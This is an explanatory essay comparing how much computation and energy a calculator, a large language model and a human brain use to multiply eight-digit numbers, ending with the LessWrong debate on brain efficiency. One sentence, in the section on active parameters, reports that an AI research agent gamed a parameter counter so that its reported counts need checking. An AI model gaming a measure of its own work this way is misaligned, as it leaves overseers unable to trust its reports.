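At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would use 3 × 10^17 FLOP in 300 seconds. Carlsmith's range of rates gives 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP. By the earlier count, a general language model that writes 2,000 tokens of working needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the central figure for the person is about 750 times higher.

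The brain and the language model are much closer in energy use. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6,000 joules in five minutes, about as much as a third of a gram of sugar supplies. The language model uses about 400 joules, not counting memory access. The 20-watt figure may be slightly high. *Vitamins and Minerals for Energy, Fatigue and Cognition* gives a resting brain's energy use as about 240 kilocalories per kilogram. If that is per day, a 1.33-kilogram brain uses about 15 watts, or about 4,600 joules in five minutes.

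### Trained mental calculators

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is a standard event in competitive mental calculation. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists Aaryan Shukla, a teenager from India, as the record holder. He solved ten problems in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or 15.5 seconds each, in Dubai on 6 December 2024. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, a list kept by enthusiasts, gives 2 minutes 25.4 seconds for the same day and place, without explaining the difference. Infobae's *La historia de Aaryan Shukla, el joven de India* (2026) repeats the Guinness time. Under the rules on the enthusiasts' list, all ten answers must be right, the clock runs without a break, and competitors may write down only the answers.

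Shukla was slightly slower at the 2024 world championship, described in World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024). He got 28 products right in ten minutes, one every 21 seconds. He lost a point for each wrong answer and scored 25, so he must have got three wrong. Few competitors come close. In the official results on the *Mental Calculation World Cup* site, 23 of the 33 people listed for multiplication scored five points or fewer in the better of two rounds.

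| Assumed rate | Pencil and paper, 300 seconds | Record pace, 15.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Energy at 20 watts | 6,000 joules | 310 joules |

At record pace, the brain uses slightly less energy than the language model does when it writes 2,000 tokens of working. At the lowest computing rate, the brain also uses fewer FLOP.

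### How much of the brain to count

All these figures cover the entire brain, most of which isn't multiplying. The brain is also controlling breathing, keeping the body upright and processing sights and sounds. There are three plausible ways to decide how much of this activity to count.

Counting the whole brain for the whole time a person spends multiplying is the closest match to how a language model's compute is calculated. The rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token includes every active parameter, even if most of them have nothing to do with arithmetic. A person who is multiplying also can't do much else, which is another reason to count the whole brain. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* describes a similar theory, in which the mental effort of concentrating on one task is measured by the value of the other tasks the person could have done instead.

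The second reason is weaker for experts. In World Mental Calculation's *marc jornet sanz interview* (2018), Jornet Sanz, who has held the eight-digit record several times, says he usually watches television or thinks about other things while he practises multiplication. Commenters on Jesse's post disagree about a similar case, the board game Go. One argues that a Go champion's brain also handles three-dimensional vision and everyday life, so comparing it with a program that only plays Go is unfair. Another replies that nobody asked for those abilities, so the resources they use count as part of using a human.

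Brain scans show that mental arithmetic mainly increases activity in parts of the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, and in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Working on paper also requires regions for vision and hand movement. It is hard to say what percentage of the brain multiplication uses, because a scan shows only where activity differs between two conditions. A region that is equally active in both won't appear on the scan, even if the calculation depends on it.

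We can measure the energy a brain uses for multiplication by counting only the increase above rest, since the brain would use most of its energy anyway. This increase is small during mental work. In 1955 Louis Sokoloff and colleagues measured blood flow and oxygen use in the brains of volunteers doing mental arithmetic and found no significant change in the whole-brain totals.

Researchers still argue about whether mental effort uses extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* reports that blood glucose stays stable during mental tasks, which some take as evidence that the brain's energy use is stable too. It also cites animal studies in which mental tasks used up glucose in particular brain regions, and human scans that show local increases in activity. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* argues that the main methods of brain imaging wouldn't work without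 substantial local increases. Both sides can be right about the measurements, because if 5% of the brain uses 20% more energy than at rest, the total rises by only 1%, which is hard to detect.

It is also unclear what to count as rest, because a person lying quietly in a scanner is still thinking. *Is Attention Really Effort?* raises the question of whether an increase should be measured against a fixed baseline, the moment before, or other parts of the brain.

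The table applies the three methods to five minutes of work on paper. The 10% and 1% shares are round-number assumptions, and the FLOP are split in proportion to energy.

| What counts | Share | FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 100% | 3 × 10^17 | 6,000 joules |
| Regions involved | 10% | 3 × 10^16 | 600 joules |
| Extra energy above rest | 1% | 3 × 10^15 | 60 joules |

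Counting only the extra energy instead of the whole brain changes the result by a factor of about a hundred, while the uncertainty in Carlsmith's rate changes it by a factor of ten thousand. With the lowest rate and only the extra energy, the estimate for a person falls to 3 × 10^13 FLOP. This is still more than thirteen orders of magnitude above a calculator's single operation, so a person uses far more computation than a calculator under any reasonable choice. But it is less than a tenth of what the language model needs with 2,000 tokens of working. The claim that people use more computation than language models therefore depends on counting the whole brain. That is the fairest choice when the model's computation includes all its active parameters, but the comparison is much less certain than the one with a calculator.

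### Why people are slow

Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than calculating it. Recalling the product of two one-digit numbers usually takes around a second, and larger products take longer, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. Many mistakes are correct answers to a neighbouring problem, such as 63, which is 7 × 9. A multiplier circuit doesn't make this kind of error because it computes each product from the digits.

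People must also keep track of intermediate results. Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, can hold only a few unrelated items, commonly estimated at four to seven. Someone using the school method mentally would have to remember the digits already produced, eventually all 64 in the eight rows, while working out the rest. Paper removes most of the need to remember them, but writing takes time. Even with paper, a person has to remember the carry while recalling the next product, and forgetting it makes the resulting digit wrong.

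Finally, people do the steps one after another. A 64-bit multiplier forms all 4,096 one-bit products at once, while a person recalls one product, adds the carry, writes a digit and then starts on the next. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, but a person still completes less than one step of arithmetic per second. Individual neurons are also slow. They fire at most a few hundred times per second, whereas a processor can complete a multiplication in about a nanosecond.

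### What changes with expertise

According to World Mental Calculation, most competitors use some form of criss-cross multiplication, which produces the answer one digit at a time. They work through the column totals described earlier, writing down the last digit of each and carrying the rest.

The method still uses all 64 one-digit products, but there are no rows to remember. The factors stay in view, so the person calculating needs to remember only a running total of up to three digits and the current position. MentalMather's *The Scale of the Task*, an anonymous web page on the technique, also gives this small memory load as the reason top mental calculators don't need an unusually large working memory.

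Criss-cross multiplication takes about 63 additions as well as the 64 products. At 15.5 seconds per problem, including the time to write the answer, each step takes an average of 0.12 seconds. Ordinary recall is several times slower, so a record holder must either overlap the steps or combine them. One way to combine them is to treat each factor as four two-digit blocks, which reduces the 64 products to 16 larger ones. Someone who knew those products by heart would have nearly a second for each.

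Practice also makes the process more automatic. Jornet Sanz says he doesn't say the numbers to himself or think about them, and "just the results come out". According to Infobae, Shukla told Guinness World Records that calculation is too fast for thinking. Such descriptions are weak evidence about what the brain is doing, since people have little insight into their own rapid mental processes. Brain scans offer some evidence that the method changes too. In 2001 Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned the German mental calculator Rüdiger Gamm and compared him with people who had no special training. He used many of the same brain regions as they did, but also some associated with long-term memory. The researchers suggested that he stored intermediate results in long-term memory and so avoided the limits of working memory. They studied only one expert, and others may use different methods.

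The limits return when the numbers get longer. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* lists three calculation times for Zacharias Dase, a German calculator who lived from 1824 to 1861. These times are historically accepted, although Dase did not work under modern rules.

| Digits in each factor | One-digit products | Dase's time | Products per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 54 seconds | 1.2 |
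| 20 | 400 | 6 minutes | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 0.3 |

From 8 to 20 digits, Dase's time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of one-digit products, as expected with the school method. With 100 digits, he worked at less than a third of his earlier speed. He may have slowed because of fatigue or because it was hard to keep his place among so many digits.

The record for mentally multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers fell from 13 minutes in 2006 to about two and a half in 2024. Human brains did not change in that time, so the fivefold improvement must come from better methods, more practice and stronger competitors. If we count everything the brain computes during the task, the computation per multiplication also fell fivefold.

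This speed requires a lot of training. Shukla says he practises for five or six hours a day. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a year of five-hour days comes to 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, enough for more than 400,000 products at his record pace. It is also about a thousand times the computation that Kreitner and colleagues used to train their small network, although Shukla's practice also has to cover division, square roots and long additions. A commenter on Jesse's post suggests estimating the computation in a brain's general education by multiplying Carlsmith's rate by a billion seconds, or about 31 years. That gives 10^24 FLOP, within a factor of ten of the computation used to train the general language model in the earlier example.

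## Why general-purpose systems need so many operations to multiply

For 12,345,678 × 87,654,321, the costs worked out for the calculator, the language model and the person compare as follows.

| System | Operations | Range | Energy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator program | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10^-12 joules | 5 × 10^-12 to 5 × 10^-10 |
| Language model, 10^11 active parameters, 2,000 tokens of working | 4 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^15 | 400 joules | 5 to 2,000 |
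| Person with pencil and paper | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 | 6,000 joules | 60 to 6,000 |

The language model's low figures are for answering directly, which usually gives a wrong answer, and its high figures are for working as long as GPT-5 does on average. The person's range reflects both uncertainty about the brain's computing rate and the choice of how much of the brain to count. The calculator's upper energy figure includes the energy an older processor uses to handle the instruction.

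Half of the language model's operations are multiplications, so it multiplies about 200 trillion pairs of numbers to produce one product, which may still be wrong. Something similar happens in the brain, where the effect of each spike depends on the strength of the synapse it crosses. In five minutes, spikes cross synapses between 3 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^17 times.

The network's many multiplications don't directly help with the problem, because the two factors are not among the numbers being multiplied. Nearly every multiplication combines a weight with a signal from the previous layer, and usually no single signal equals a factor such as 12,345,678.

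### One machine imitating another

A machine that does a task by imitating another machine's steps has an emulation overhead. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the example of a laptop multiplying two numbers. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip does the multiplication. The simulation takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop must track at least thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors as they change.

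The overhead depends on how closely the imitation follows the original. Byrnes also describes emulators, programs that let a PC run games for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with a 3 MHz processor. One programmer tried to write a perfectly faithful emulator, and it struggled to keep pace with the console on a 3 GHz PC, whose clock is a thousand times faster. That ratio understates the extra computation, because a modern processor also does more in each cycle. Less faithful emulators ran well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, although they needed patches for some games. Another program simulates every transistor in very old games, and in 2011 even the fastest PC could not run Pong (1972) on it at full speed.

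The network with hand-set weights, which copies a multiplier circuit gate by gate, closely resembles the simulated calculator. It needs about 20,000 FLOP to do the work of one machine instruction. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* goes further and describes a network that emulates a whole computer with a simple set of instructions. The network's input holds the program and its memory, and its output becomes the next input, so each loop requires another pass through all the layers.

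A language model that writes out long multiplication adds a further level, because the chip runs the network and the network reproduces the steps a person would write on paper. The school method takes about two hundred steps here, so if the total is 4 × 10^14 FLOP, each step, such as working out 7 × 8 and adding a carry, takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP.

In a test by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT OSS 120B got most of its products right by writing out its working. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that multiplying two numbers is nearly impossible for language models without external tools. The paper proposes executing programs inside the transformer instead.

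Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures are for a computer that imitates a brain, so some of the person's 3 × 10^17 operations may be overhead from the imitation. Byrnes guesses that software using the brain's methods directly would need about a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate its neurons, though he says he has no justification for this figure. If he is right, the person's total falls to 3 × 10^15 operations. The energy figure stays the same, because it comes from the brain itself.

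### Every active parameter takes part

A multiplier circuit contains only the gates that multiplication needs. A dense network uses every weight for every token, whether the text is arithmetic or poetry. The general model in the example has 10^11 active parameters, about 850 times as many as the small network that scored 97.8% on multiplication, so it uses about 850 times as many operations per token.

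Some arithmetic needs far fewer parameters. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent designed a five-parameter transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The run took eight minutes and cost $1.05, and the transformer got all 10,010 test sums right. Addition is much easier than multiplication, though, and much of the knowledge is built into the network's design, such as a position signal that repeats every 11 tokens. The agent also gamed the parameter counter in its next session, so the parameter counts it reports need checking.

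In a comment on Byrnes's post, Jacob Cannell argues that storing information more compactly means doing more computation to look it up. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in little memory, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A search tree takes up more memory but can find the point among a billion entries in about 30 steps, while a network with a billion parameters uses all of them.

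Cannell thinks the brain uses the larger, sparser form, but that doesn't necessarily mean it needs fewer operations. Byrnes estimates that the brain's language areas use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds of thought, and that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, uses 3 × 10^11 to process one token and learn from it. Cannell estimates between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain and about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3, which makes them roughly equal. Both comparisons depend on a guess about how much thinking one token represents.

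### One piece of text at a time

A processor reads each factor whole, but a language model needs a full pass through the network for each token, which may hold only part of a number. In the small network of Kreitner and colleagues, giving each number a single token reduced the count from about 50 tokens per problem to eight, which cuts computation about sixfold if the network size stays the same. A general model that writes 2,000 tokens of working uses 250 times as many as the eight-token version.

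A transformer can turn digits into a single number with little computation. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a transformer with hand-written weights that finds the smallest prime factor of any number up to 99,999. Its attention step takes a weighted average of the five digits, with weights in the ratio 10,000 : 1,000 : 100 : 10 : 1. Multiplying the average by 11,111, the sum of the terms in that ratio, gives the number itself.

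The next layer has a unit for each of the 65 primes up to 316. Each unit divides the number by its prime and becomes active only if the result is whole, which it detects with a cosine that peaks at whole numbers. For 20,677, the units for 23, 29 and 31 become active, and the network keeps the smallest, 23. The design is meant to be exact for every number in its range. It uses the chip's own arithmetic operations, so it avoids the extra operations needed to imitate gates.

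Writing one digit at a time also helps a network calculate. The five-parameter adder handles carries only by using the digits it has already written. Some of the tokens a network writes are therefore part of the calculation, and removing them would require more layers or other mechanisms.

### Exact work with imprecise parts

The prime-factor network uses 64-bit numbers, but the standard 16-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 2,048. A program can still use this format to multiply the example's factors exactly by splitting them into blocks of five bits. Each product of two blocks is at most 31 × 31 = 961, which the format represents exactly. The factors need five and six blocks, so there are 30 small products. Separating carries and combining the results takes perhaps one or two hundred more operations. With a good method, low precision therefore increases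 the number of operations by a factor of about a hundred.

Random errors are a separate problem. If each of two hundred steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%. Doing each step three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 94% for only three times the work, if the errors are independent. Human errors are often not independent, since a person who remembers 7 × 8 as 63 may do so again.

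A system that represents an entire number as the strength of a noisy signal needs many more operations. Averaging signals reduces the error in proportion to the square root of their number, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many signals. If each signal is off by about 10%, it takes about 10^14 signals to reach one part in 10^8, the accuracy needed for an eight-digit number. A human brain has only about 10^11 neurons, so it has to work with single digits or small groups of digits.

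Noise may also explain some of the brain's size. Byrnes quotes a commenter, AI_WAIFU, who suggests that brains have far more synapses than their information requires, partly to make up for neurons that fire unreliably or die. Neither gives evidence on how many of the extra synapses serve this purpose.

### The price of programmable hardware

Flexibility takes a lot of energy even in conventional chips. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011), an updated version of a 2010 study, compared a chip containing four general-purpose processors with a circuit built only to compress high-definition video. The general-purpose chip used 500 times as much energy per frame.

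Compressing one frame took about 8.6 billion instructions at 140 picojoules each. The arithmetic was mostly on 8- to 16-bit numbers and needed only a few hundred femtojoules per operation. The rest of the energy went to fetching and decoding instructions, moving data in and out of registers, and control.

Hameed and colleagues then customised the processors in two stages:

| Design | Energy compared with the dedicated circuit |
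|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 500 times |
| With units that apply one instruction to many numbers | 50 times |
| With custom instructions for video compression | under 3 times |

In the second design, about 90% of the energy was still overhead, although each processor did more than ten operations per cycle. The third succeeded because one instruction triggered hundreds of operations. For example, to find matching blocks in successive frames, a custom unit compared 256 pixels in one cycle and kept the data in custom storage. The final encoding step improved much less because each operation in it depends on the one before.

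The customised chip was still programmable, so most of the 500-fold penalty came from using a separate instruction for each tiny piece of work. The calculator in the example also does a lot of work with one instruction, since its multiply instruction sets off tens of thousands of gates at once.

Even so, the multiply instruction has some overhead. In *Accelerator-Rich Architectures*, Cong, Ghodrat and colleagues (2014) estimate that a 32-bit multiplication uses 120 picojoules in a processor's computing units and 7 picojoules in dedicated logic, a ratio of 17. The ratio may be too high, because the processor figure comes from a model that assumes circuits that use a lot of power. Cong and colleagues also estimate that computing units use only 26% of a processor's energy, while supporting flexible instructions uses 64%.

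Layers of software can add more to energy use than flexible hardware does. Cong and colleagues cite an encryption circuit that handled about 85 times as many bits per joule as a program on one small processor, and about three million times as many as Java code on another. Java programs usually run on a simulated machine, and the extra work of simulating it probably explains much of the difference between the two ratios.

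Programmability matters less for a chip that runs neural networks. Hameed and colleagues point out that floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video compression, so the overhead is a smaller share of the total. By the earlier figures, a chip uses about one picojoule per FLOP, which is about seven times the 0.15 picojoules needed for the arithmetic itself, but this overhead doesn't increase the number of FLOP.

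### What better design can remove

Most of the language model's 4 × 10^14 FLOP can be traced through networks that have already appeared.

| System | FLOP | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One multiply instruction | 1 | |
| Network with hand-set weights | 2 × 10^4 | 20,000 times |
| Trained network, 117 million parameters, 8 tokens | 2 × 10^9 | 100,000 times |
| 10^11 active parameters, still 8 tokens | 1.6 × 10^12 | 850 times |
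| 10^11 active parameters, 2,000 tokens | 4 × 10^14 | 250 times |

The fourth row is hypothetical, because a general model limited to eight tokens would usually get the answer wrong. The causes also overlap. For instance, the step from hand-set to trained weights includes both multiplications by weights that contribute nothing and the redundancy of a solution found by training. The small network also had to learn other number tasks and some text.

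Better design has already reduced the number of unused parameters by dividing networks into the parallel blocks described earlier. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small routing network selects the blocks, or experts, for each token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to measure how much computation this saves. They divided the computation needed to train a dense model by the computation needed to train a mixture-of-experts model to the same error.

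One of their models had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion, about a twentieth, were active. After training on the same trillion tokens, it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and used less than a seventh of the computation. The saving was smaller than twentyfold because the model needed nearly three times as many total parameters as the dense one. Cannell describes this trade-off of using more memory to reduce computation.

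Tian and colleagues found that the saving grew as the active share fell and as the training budget rose. Their main test used about 10^22 FLOP, hundreds of times less than it took to train the general model in the earlier example, so the trend may not continue that far. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains theoretically when extra experts mainly reduce computation by a constant factor, without making errors fall faster as computation increases. In those cases, larger budgets would not bring larger savings.

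If the general model in the example were dense, a sevenfold saving would reduce its computation from 4 × 10^14 to about 6 × 10^13 FLOP. If its 10^11 active parameters are already selected from a larger total, the 4 × 10^14 figure includes the saving. In either case, the selected experts still have to imitate the steps of multiplication, because routing does not turn them into multiplier circuits.

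Adaptive computation varies the amount of work with the difficulty of the problem. A standard transformer does nearly the same work for every token, so the simplest way to vary its total work is to change how many tokens it writes. Qwen3 235B got more than three times as many products right with reasoning as without, but wrote about 260 times as many tokens. A model that can turn reasoning on or off saves computation on easy problems like 7 × 8, but still needs many tokens for an eight-digit product. Better reasoning can reduce that number, and GPT OSS 120B needed less than a third as many tokens as Qwen3.

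Networks can also repeat some of their layers. In another task in *Infinity Machine*, the agent improved a small language model with a design that used four blocks of layers twice each. Repeating blocks adds steps of calculation without adding parameters, which helps when memory is limited, but each repeat takes as many operations as a new block would. This network always used each of those blocks twice, whereas an adaptive version would stop early on easy tokens.

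A general model needs some operations just to read the question and recognise that it calls for multiplication. In the example, this takes about 19 tokens, or 4 × 10^12 FLOP with 10^11 active parameters. Better number formats would remove only a few of those tokens. Using fewer active parameters would reduce the FLOP per token, but the model still needs enough parameters to interpret questions it has not seen before.

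## What the arithmetic gap can and cannot show about general-purpose AI

Better design could remove many of the operations that a language model uses for multiplication, but that doesn't settle whether similar reductions are possible in other work, such as seeing, writing or planning. A January 2022 debate on the internet forum LessWrong covers most of the arguments on both sides.

### The 2022 exchange

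In *Brain Efficiency*, the post that began the discussion, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency and that its circuits for tasks like vision take close to the fewest possible steps. If he is right, a machine that matched the brain would have made most of the possible efficiency gains, so AI would be unlikely to far surpass the brain soon afterwards.

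Two footnotes narrow the claim. One restricts it to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Cannell concedes that the case for the brain's inefficiency at multiplying large numbers is "quite strong", with possible exceptions such as the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for fast mental calculation. The other footnote excludes learned software, meaning the multi-step procedures people use to develop physical theories or design algorithms. Long multiplication is such a procedure.

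A commenter called FeepingCreature objected that Cannell was judging the brain by the computation needed to imitate it. That amounts to asking "how much brain do you need to simulate one brain", and the answer is always one. Nobody knows how much of that computation thinking requires, so brains and deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) could both be using orders of magnitude more than they need. Cannell replied that he had compared the brain with physical limits, not with an emulation.

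Another commenter then gave arithmetic as an example, since people and GPT-3 are both extremely inefficient at it compared with a processor instruction. The commenter took FeepingCreature to be asking how many other tasks are like that. Cannell answered that such tasks are "simply traditional computer science". He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means doing the things the brain does very efficiently, not what computers are already good at.

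In a comment, a third person imagined an algorithm that does everything the brain does, but better and with a millionth of the computation. Under Cannell's definition, discovering it would make AGI impossible, because brains would no longer do anything efficiently that computers did not. Cannell thought that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who thought otherwise. The commenter admitted having little evidence that it exists, but thought the only evidence against it was that neither evolution nor people had found it.

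After this exchange, Cannell revised his introduction to make clear that he meant only the kinds of computation brains tend to learn, so the footnote about multiplication may have come from the discussion.

### From one task to most tasks

Nobody in the thread set out the argument for a large room for improvement in full. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A large language model uses about 10^14 operations or more to multiply two eight-digit numbers with any reliability, and a calculator uses one.
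2. So multiplication has a far cheaper algorithm than the one the language model uses.
3. Most other cognitive tasks also have far cheaper algorithms than the ones that brains and networks use.
4. People or AI systems can find these algorithms and combine them in one general-purpose system.
5. So general-purpose AI could do most of its work with a tiny fraction of the computation it uses now.

The first two statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from them. We can generalize from multiplication to most tasks only if they share whatever lets it be done with so little computation.

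Multiplication takes little computation partly because it has a short, exact definition. A circuit with fewer than 4,000 gates gives the right product for every pair of factors of the same lengths as those in the example. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions have no small circuit. There are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or no to every string of n bits, and far fewer small circuits, so nearly all of these functions need on the order of 2^n/n gates. The example's factors have 51 bits in total, and a typical yes-or-no function of 51 bits needs about 4 × 10^13 gates, about ten billion times as many as the entire multiplication.

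The tasks people care about aren't typical functions either, since a brain with 10^11 neurons can do them. They fall somewhere between multiplication and a random table of answers, but Shannon's argument can't show where.

Many of them also depend on a lot of knowledge. A system can't work out what dogs look like or what a French word means from a short definition, so it has to store this information. In a discussion on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. The need for this knowledge limits how small a system can be, but it is a weaker reason to expect many operations, because a search tree can find one entry among a huge number in a few steps.

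The causes of the arithmetic gap better support the third statement. Dense networks use all their weights on every task, so some of the waste must extend beyond arithmetic. But this supports savings far smaller than a factor of 10^14. Tian and colleagues, for example, got a valuable saving of roughly sevenfold from mixture-of-experts models.

The fourth statement needs its own evidence, because an efficient algorithm saves no computation until someone finds it. Karatsuba's faster multiplication method takes only a few lines to explain, yet nobody seems to have noticed it for thousands of years.

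### Which tasks count as cognition

Cannell's reply is historically accurate. One of his critics in the thread traced the division to the first computers, which did arithmetic because people are so bad at it that even vacuum tubes were an improvement. In this account, AI is the field left after removing every task that is easy to do perfectly.

This sorting biases the evidence in both directions. People built computers to do multiplication, so treating it as a typical task makes the gap look much larger than it is on average. The open problems in AI exclude tasks for which people have already found efficient algorithms, so looking only at the open problems makes such algorithms seem rarer than they are.

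Cannell's definition makes the second bias permanent. If a task stops counting as part of AGI once someone finds a program that does it with little computation, no discovery can refute the claim that AGI tasks need a lot of computation. The claim becomes true by definition, so it no longer predicts how much computation a machine will need for a particular job, such as translating a contract.

Cannell also makes a falsifiable claim that no algorithm can do the tasks the brain evolved to do with many orders of magnitude less computation. A fair test would start with a list of tasks drawn up before anyone knew how computers would come to do them. It would include chess and weather forecasting, as well as vision and understanding ordinary language, which researchers once expected to require general intelligence. Computers now do these last two well, but with large neural networks. So far, that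 counts against the idea that most cognition has an algorithm that needs little computation.

### What evolution prepared the brain to do

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. A likely explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while written arithmetic is only a few thousand years old.

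*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* compares how computers and humans calculate. Computers do arithmetic with as few gates and switching operations as possible. Human calculation is unnatural and takes laborious learning, and it uses tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems to process about one digit per second.

The brain has plenty of parts for arithmetic. A 64-bit multiplier takes about 24,000 gates, so if each of the brain's 10^11 neurons worked as a single gate, the brain could hold about four million multipliers. Even if each multiplication took a full second, they would finish four million products per second, while a person with pencil and paper needs five minutes for one. Most of the gap between a person and a calculator therefore exists because the brain's wiring is poorly suited to multiplication.

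When the neural wiring suits the task, the gap can almost disappear. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes the retina as having about a million effective pixels. At each one, dozens of neurons detect whether there is an edge, about ten times a second. An efficient computer vision program needs over 100 calculations for a similar detection, which is only a few per neuron.

Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain and estimated that matching it would take about 10^14 calculations per second. The estimate assumes that the brain's other neurons do about as much computation as those in the visual system, which FeepingCreature questioned. Edge detection is also unusually well understood. We can't make the same comparison for conversation or planning because nobody has an equally simple program for them.

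A task can be new to evolution without a huge gap in efficiency between brains and computers. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, although hardly anyone else could. This is a guess, but a factor of 30 is far smaller than the factor of 10^17 between a person and a calculator.

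Moravec's observation also weakens Cannell's side of the argument. Programming, accounting, law and research mathematics are at least as recent as written arithmetic, and they make up much of the work that companies want AI to do. Evolution had no time to adapt the brain to any of them, so Cannell's claim of near-optimal circuits covers only the older abilities these jobs draw on, such as vision and memory. However, a task's newness only removes a reason to think the brain does it efficiently, and doesn't show that an algorithm that needs less computation exists.

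Another commenter asked whether the same measures would show that animals' brains are also close to optimal. If so, a brain can be physically efficient and still lack most human abilities. In the same thread, Cannell attributes the human advantage to language, which lets people pass on mental programs that would otherwise die with them. He thinks this change could happen only once. But by his own account, a large gain in ability came mainly from learned software, which his post leaves out.

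### Similar features in brains and networks

Cannell's main evidence against much more efficient algorithms for natural tasks is that evolution and engineering produced similar solutions. V1, the first area of the brain's visual cortex, contains cells that respond to edges at particular angles. Networks trained on natural images usually develop similar edge detectors in their first layers. According to a mathematical theory called sparse coding, this is a good solution because edge detectors can represent a natural image with only a few active at once. Cannell reasons that if two very different searches arrive at the same design, the design is probably near the best.

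More recent studies support part of this. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) breaks down the internal representations of 162 vision networks into dimensions, each capturing some property of the images. Many dimensions recurred across networks. These shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgements, and activity in a high-level visual area of macaque monkeys, better than network-specific dimensions did. But the network-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each network's overall representation.

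Evidence is mixed on whether better networks become more like brains. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares vision networks with brain scans of people looking at the same images. As the networks' performance rose, they became more similar to each other and to the human visual cortex. In some high-level visual areas, the similarity reached about 60% of the maximum that noise in the scans allows.

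Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend reverses at higher accuracy. They tested how well networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, predicted recorded activity in monkey neurons. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity, and got worse as accuracy rose further. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that beat people at recognising objects matched the neurons only as well as a 2019 network called MobileNetV3.

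The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that were most useful for recognising the object. The network that agreed best with people captured about half of the variation in what they marked. More accurate networks agreed much less, because they relied more on features such as background textures and even labels in the picture. Training networks to use the same parts of the picture as people also made them better at predicting the neurons' responses.

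The two studies measured different brains in different ways, which may explain why they disagree. Even so, the monkey results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every good vision system must approach a single best solution. There seem to be at least two ways to recognise objects well, and the one less like human vision scores higher on this test.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the similarities. An organism's "Umwelt" is the part of the world that it can perceive and finds important. Bees, for example, can't see red, but they see ultraviolet light because it reveals patterns on flowers that matter to them. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals and resources overlap. On this view, several solutions can be equally good, each for a different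 purpose.

One of their examples is vision. People see sharply only in a small central part of the visual field, and processing everything at that sharpness would require a brain about ten times as large. The brain avoids most of that processing by ignoring detail it rarely needs. A machine with other goals would have to save resources elsewhere. Cannell's claim is consistent with this, since he writes that the two searches converge "given the same constraints".

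Computers work under different constraints from brains. Another commenter compared the brain to a bird, which flies very efficiently per calorie. Aeroplanes burn cheap fuel and fly faster than birds, and people usually care more about journey time. What counts as efficient depends on which resource is scarce, and brains evolved under much tighter limits on food energy than data centres face on electricity.

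Brains and computers also differ in speed. Cannell estimates that the brain recognises an image in at most about a hundred steps, because neurons are slow. A commenter replied that evolution could never have found a method that used fewer operations in total but needed 1,000 steps in a row. The commenter's example was calculating a sine on a computer. With two clock cycles, the program has to look up the answer in a giant table. With ten, it can first bring the number into a standard range and use a much smaller table, and with 200 it can calculate the answer without any table.

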